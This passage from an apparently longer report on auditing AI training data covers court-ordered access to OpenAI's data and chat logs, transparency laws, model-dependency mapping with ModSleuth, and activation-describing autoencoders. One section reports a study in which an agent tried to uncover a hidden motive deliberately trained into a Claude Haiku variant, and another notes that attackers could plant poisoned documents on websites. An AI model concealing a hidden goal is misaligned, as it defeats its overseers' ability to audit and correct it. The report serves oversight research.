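The stopping rule from the Uber case would also fail. If a classifier spread the 220 prompts evenly over its top 10,000 results, the first 1,000 would contain only 22 of them. That is 2.2% of the results reviewed, well under the rule's 10% threshold, so the review would pause for validation with a recall of 10%.

An outsider who saw the rejected documents could learn that the developer had defined flattery too narrowly, just as the FTC hoped to learn about Uber's definition of responsiveness, but not which documents caused the behaviour. To test that, the outsider could choose a set of documents the developer had passed over, and the developer could remove them and retrain the model. If this reduced the behaviour clearly more than removing a random set of the same size, the search had missed something important. This would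 be a more decisive challenge than any available in court, but for now it is practical only for post-training data or small models.

A neutral expert could choose the samples, write the planted documents and decide whether a challenge justified a retraining run, but one might be hard to find. Even in e-discovery, the same few people appear in different roles. Grossman was the special master in *Broiler Chicken* and Uber's expert in the passengers' case, where the plaintiffs' expert was Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article. Probably even fewer people can search a large model's training data, and many of them presumably work for developers.

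A remedy for a failed search is the hardest part of the court process to reproduce in a developer's internal audit. Hixson could tell Uber that he might order it to retrain its classifier if the sample showed that reviewers had trained it badly, but nobody has that power over an internal audit. A contract with an outside auditor could provide a weaker version by requiring the developer, after a failed test, either to pay for another search or to publish the failure. Without such a clause, a developer that dislikes the result of a sample can end the audit.

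## Who can search a developer's training data

Most of the searches described so far relied on developers who publish their training data. The largest commercial developers keep theirs private, and lawsuits are the best-documented way outsiders have gained access to it.

### Copyright suits against OpenAI

According to Futurism, the first outsiders to inspect OpenAI's training data represented authors who were suing the company for copyright infringement, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could view it only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted terms like these.

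The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that other publishers joined it, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the court papers call these publishers, describe their attempts to search the data in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. OpenAI disputes their account.

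At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where they could search the data themselves on laptops, and the court ordered OpenAI to set one up. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress.

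That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. The lawyers had by then spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). At 20 documents an hour, one person could read 3,000 documents in that time, as many as a *Broiler Chicken* sample contains. The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

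#### What an inspector may do

A separate set of rules covers the data Microsoft used to post-train OpenAI's models. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets them out:

- The publishers' lawyers and experts work on a secured laptop in a room Microsoft chooses, without phones or storage devices.
- Microsoft supplies search tools. Anyone who wants other software must provide a licensed copy seven days ahead, and Microsoft may refuse it on reasonable grounds.
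- With notice, a search program can run around the clock for several days.
- Inspectors may write down hit counts and match scores, but may not copy any of the data into their notes.
- To take an extract away, they ask Microsoft for a copy of a limited portion. Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object.

An auditor could do some of the work described in earlier sections under these rules, but not all of it.

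| Method | What it needs besides the text | Under the Microsoft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | search software | yes |
| Reading a random sample | time | yes |
| Semantic search or an LLM judge | a second model and enough computing power | only if Microsoft approves the software and the laptop can run it |
| Influence functions and probes | the weights of the model under audit | no, since the rules cover only data |
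| Removal and retraining | the weights, the training code and many chips | no |

The auditor could therefore estimate how many documents show a behaviour, but could not test which ones caused it.

Publishers have an easier search than auditors because they can use their own articles as queries. An auditor investigating a model's flattery has no equivalent set of texts to search for.

#### Whether OpenAI could search its data all along

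The publishers' main complaint is that OpenAI had already searched for their content while telling the court that such searches were impractical. They point to an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which first appeared in June 2024 as a search term in an email attachment. An OpenAI witness testified about it in April 2026, six weeks after the parties had finished gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say his testimony contradicts OpenAI's earlier statements, but the public version of their motion blacks out most of it, so outsiders cannot judge how capable OpenAI's search tools were.

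OpenAI had said that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers asked for. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 reply to the publishers' sanctions motion, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process. On 4 September, OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the court to decide the publishers' claims without a trial.

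Whoever is right, the dispute shows that outsiders who search with their own tools can't know whether the developer has better ones or has already run the same search. An audit contract could require the developer to list its search tools and every earlier search for the behaviour, with the results.

### Samples of what the model wrote

The publishers also wanted records of ChatGPT's conversations, to see how often it reproduced their articles. An auditor could use such records to measure how often a model behaves in an unwanted way with real users.

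The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). If OpenAI had chosen the conversations with its own search, the publishers could not have measured the search's recall, because they could not have found out what it missed.

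A similar dispute arose in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers sued over song lyrics. A magistrate judge in California ordered a sample of five million prompts and answers in May 2025. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 reproduces protected text. Random samples of the three sizes would then give these results:

| Conversations in the sample | Expected number reproducing protected text | 95% margin of error on that number |
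|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | 28% |
| 20 million | 200 | 14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 6% |

How OpenAI assembled its sample matters more than the sample's size, because even the smallest sample would give a usable estimate if it were random. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million selected conversations because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together these are nearly a tenth of the sample. If people are more likely to delete certain kinds of conversation, the replacements will under-represent those kinds, and a larger sample would have the same bias. The publishers claim that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

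OpenAI also used an AI tool to black out personal details. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable".

In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An auditor should also ask for records from before a developer added such a filter, because later records show what the filter lets through, which may be quite different from what the model learned.

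Old records may no longer exist. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all conversation logs that it would otherwise delete. *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* records a later order for two simple random samples of the preserved logs, covering American users over one month. In October 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs. An auditor who might need logs should agree with the developer in advance on how long to keep them.

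### What the law lets auditors see

Without a lawsuit, auditors have to rely on transparency laws or the developer's consent. These laws mostly require developers to provide documents about a model rather than its training data.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Act's preamble suggests listing the main data collections and describing the other sources, while taking trade secrets into account. An auditor could use such a list to decide which collections to ask about, but not to search the training data for a phrase or draw a random sample from it.

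The Act provides for access to data in one situation. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, can get full access to the training data of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, when their work requires it. Private auditors do not have this power. The power also may not cover the training data of a general-purpose model that the high-risk system uses but someone else built.

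New York's RAISE Act relies on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, neither of which contains training data. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But an auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework without examining its training data, so the audit requirement helps with data searches only if auditors can also demand that data.

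### Fully open models

Anyone can search the training data of OLMo and Tülu without the developer's permission, so the developer can't choose which searches outsiders run or hide the ones that fail. Murray and colleagues searched Tülu 3's SFT data with TURF, and Reddy and colleagues searched it using a gradient-based method. Anyone who doubts either result can download the same examples, try another method and retrain the model.

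Even so, published data can differ from the data a model trained on. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min found that after training one Olmo 3 model, the Allen Institute for AI changed a dataset meant for reproducing that model. The dataset now contains only the word "[REMOVED]" in place of some redacted PDFs, so a search of the current version would miss anything the model learned from those documents. NVIDIA published some reinforcement learning data with placeholders that users must fill by running a script that fetches examples from other collections. In one mixture, the missing examples from two collections made up 6.8% of the total.

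### Which collections to search

Someone with complete access to one model's training data may still miss part of the explanation for its behaviour, because other models wrote, filtered or graded much of that data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that uses public documents to trace these connections between models.

ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in four steps:

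1. It gathers a model's official papers, web pages and code.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which names refer to the same thing. If a paper gives only a family name, such as "Olmo 3 32B", it records the uncertainty instead of guessing the exact version.
3. It links each item to those it depends on, and rejects any link without a supporting passage in the sources.
4. It repeats the process for the models and datasets it has found.

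A direct dependency affects what the model learns. It could be a dataset, a model used to generate training examples, or a classifier used to filter web pages. An indirect dependency, such as a test for comparing versions of the model, affects the developers' decisions but is not part of training.

Adhikesaven and colleagues applied ModSleuth to four unusually well-documented releases. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second Claude model confirmed against the sources, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose AI system given the same task. The table uses a broader count that includes dependencies found while investigating other models. Some dependencies belong to more than one model.

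| Model | Dependencies | Share from outside the developer's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 481 | 75% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1,023 | 76% |
| DR Tulu | 62 | 82% |
| SmolLM3 | 127 | 76% |

Some chains were eight steps long. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute, lists OpenAI models as the source of DR Tulu's training data. An appendix also lists examples from another tool, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor who knew only about the OpenAI models might test the wrong teacher model when tracing a trait that DR Tulu had learned.

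Models can also influence training without writing any of the text. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, learned from mathematical web pages selected by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. If those ratings favoured a certain style, SmolLM3 could have picked it up from pages Llama never wrote. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a Qwen model judged some answers that no program could check. Reading the pages or prompts one at a time would not reveal either influence.

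An auditor doesn't have to search every collection in the chain. If a helper model wrote 500 answers ending in "Stay curious!", all 500 are in the student's own SFT data, and the auditor can test whether they caused the habit by removing them. The helper's training data may explain why it wrote them, which would help prevent a repeat, but the auditor can usually learn enough by testing the helper for the same habit. If the cause lies in a classifier or a judge, the auditor should also ask for the material it rejected, because identifying its bias requires comparing that material with what it accepted.

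#### How complete the map is

Nobody knows how many dependencies ModSleuth missed, and the searches it is meant to support have the same problem. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to build a complete list by hand for comparison, but many hours of work on a single model did not produce a reasonably exhaustive one. Their results therefore count confirmed links but do not measure recall, and they describe the map as a lower bound. It covers only what developers disclose, so a secretive developer's model may seem to depend on very little.

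Claude models did both the searching and the checking, so both steps could contain the same mistakes. Still, the results show how scattered the evidence is. About 24% of the links ModSleuth proposed had support only in training code, and 31% only in technical reports. An auditor who read just a model's web page would miss most of the proposed links.

### Auditing without the data

An auditor who has only a model's weights can still inspect its activations, and a new method, the natural language autoencoder, turns these into text. It uses two language models. The first takes an activation vector from the model under audit and writes a short description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone.

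Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as

1 − (average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²) / (average of |**h** − **m**|²)

Here **h** is the original vector, **ĥ** is the reconstruction and **m** is the average of all the vectors. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the two models on summaries written by Claude.

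Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of its method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and tried to identify the motive without access to any training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools for inspecting activations.

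The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's activations. They had a fair reason, because they had found that the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change also favours the method they were testing. Even so, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs. At a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out from the wrong ones. Searching the training data would be one way to do that.

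#### When more data made the audit worse

Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the most revealing documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the agents expected bad behaviour to come from post-training, so they mostly searched the post-training data when they had it. The autoencoder improved results for agents with all the data, but not for those with only pretraining data, which often found the documents by keyword almost immediately. An auditor with full access should therefore decide in advance how to divide the search between training stages, instead of searching mainly where they expect to find the cause.

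#### From a description to a document

The method has also led researchers to a fault in real training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on very slight evidence, that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the SFT data but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples in the data.

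A keyword search for "Russian" would probably have missed the examples, since neither the prompts nor the answers needed to mention the language. The researchers do not report removing the examples and retraining, so the match is good evidence of the cause but not a direct test of it.

The descriptions also sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, so the researchers trust general themes more than specific claims. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

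Some outsiders can afford the training. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $1,400 at the price Goodfire quotes. An outsider could do the same for any open-weight model of that size, but would need the developer to give them access to the activations of a closed model.

### Reasons for secrecy and possible answers

Developers have three main reasons to withhold training data. Competitors could copy the choice and proportions of the data, which are trade secrets. The data may contain personal information. Attackers could use a published copy to see which websites the training set draws from and plant poisoned documents on them. Developers presumably also worry that publishing the data would give copyright owners evidence against them.

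Courts have dealt with trade secrets by restricting who sees the data. Under the Microsoft rules, only approved people may enter the room, and they must treat everything they see as highly confidential. The same approach could work for auditors, but an auditor who is not allowed to quote documents will struggle to convince the public of a finding. The rules let the publishers request extracts for court filings, and an audit agreement would need a similar exception for published reports.

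Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing conversations than to releasing public web pages. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the order to preserve logs threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and ignored their choices about deletion. When Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations, she found that it had not explained how doing so would put users at risk, given the court's confidentiality order and the removal of identifying details. The 19 billion redactions show that a developer can also protect privacy so thoroughly that nobody can use the sample.

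The developer could also run the auditor's searches on its own machines. The publishers repeatedly asked OpenAI to do this, and it would avoid most of the delays of working in a secure room. The auditor would write the queries and receive hit counts, then use the secure room only to read random samples of the documents that matched and those that didn't. To check that the developer ran each search on the whole collection, a neutral expert could plant a few documents in it without telling the developer which ones.

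An auditor would have no way to notice if the developer left a dataset out of the collection it provided, whether by mistake or on purpose. One remedy is for the developer to compute a cryptographic hash of every training file (a short code that changes if the file does) and deposit the list of hashes with a third party before training begins. The auditor could later check the files against the list, and the developer would not have to publish any of them. If a model has already been trained without such a record, the auditor has to rely on the developer's word or on any surviving training logs.
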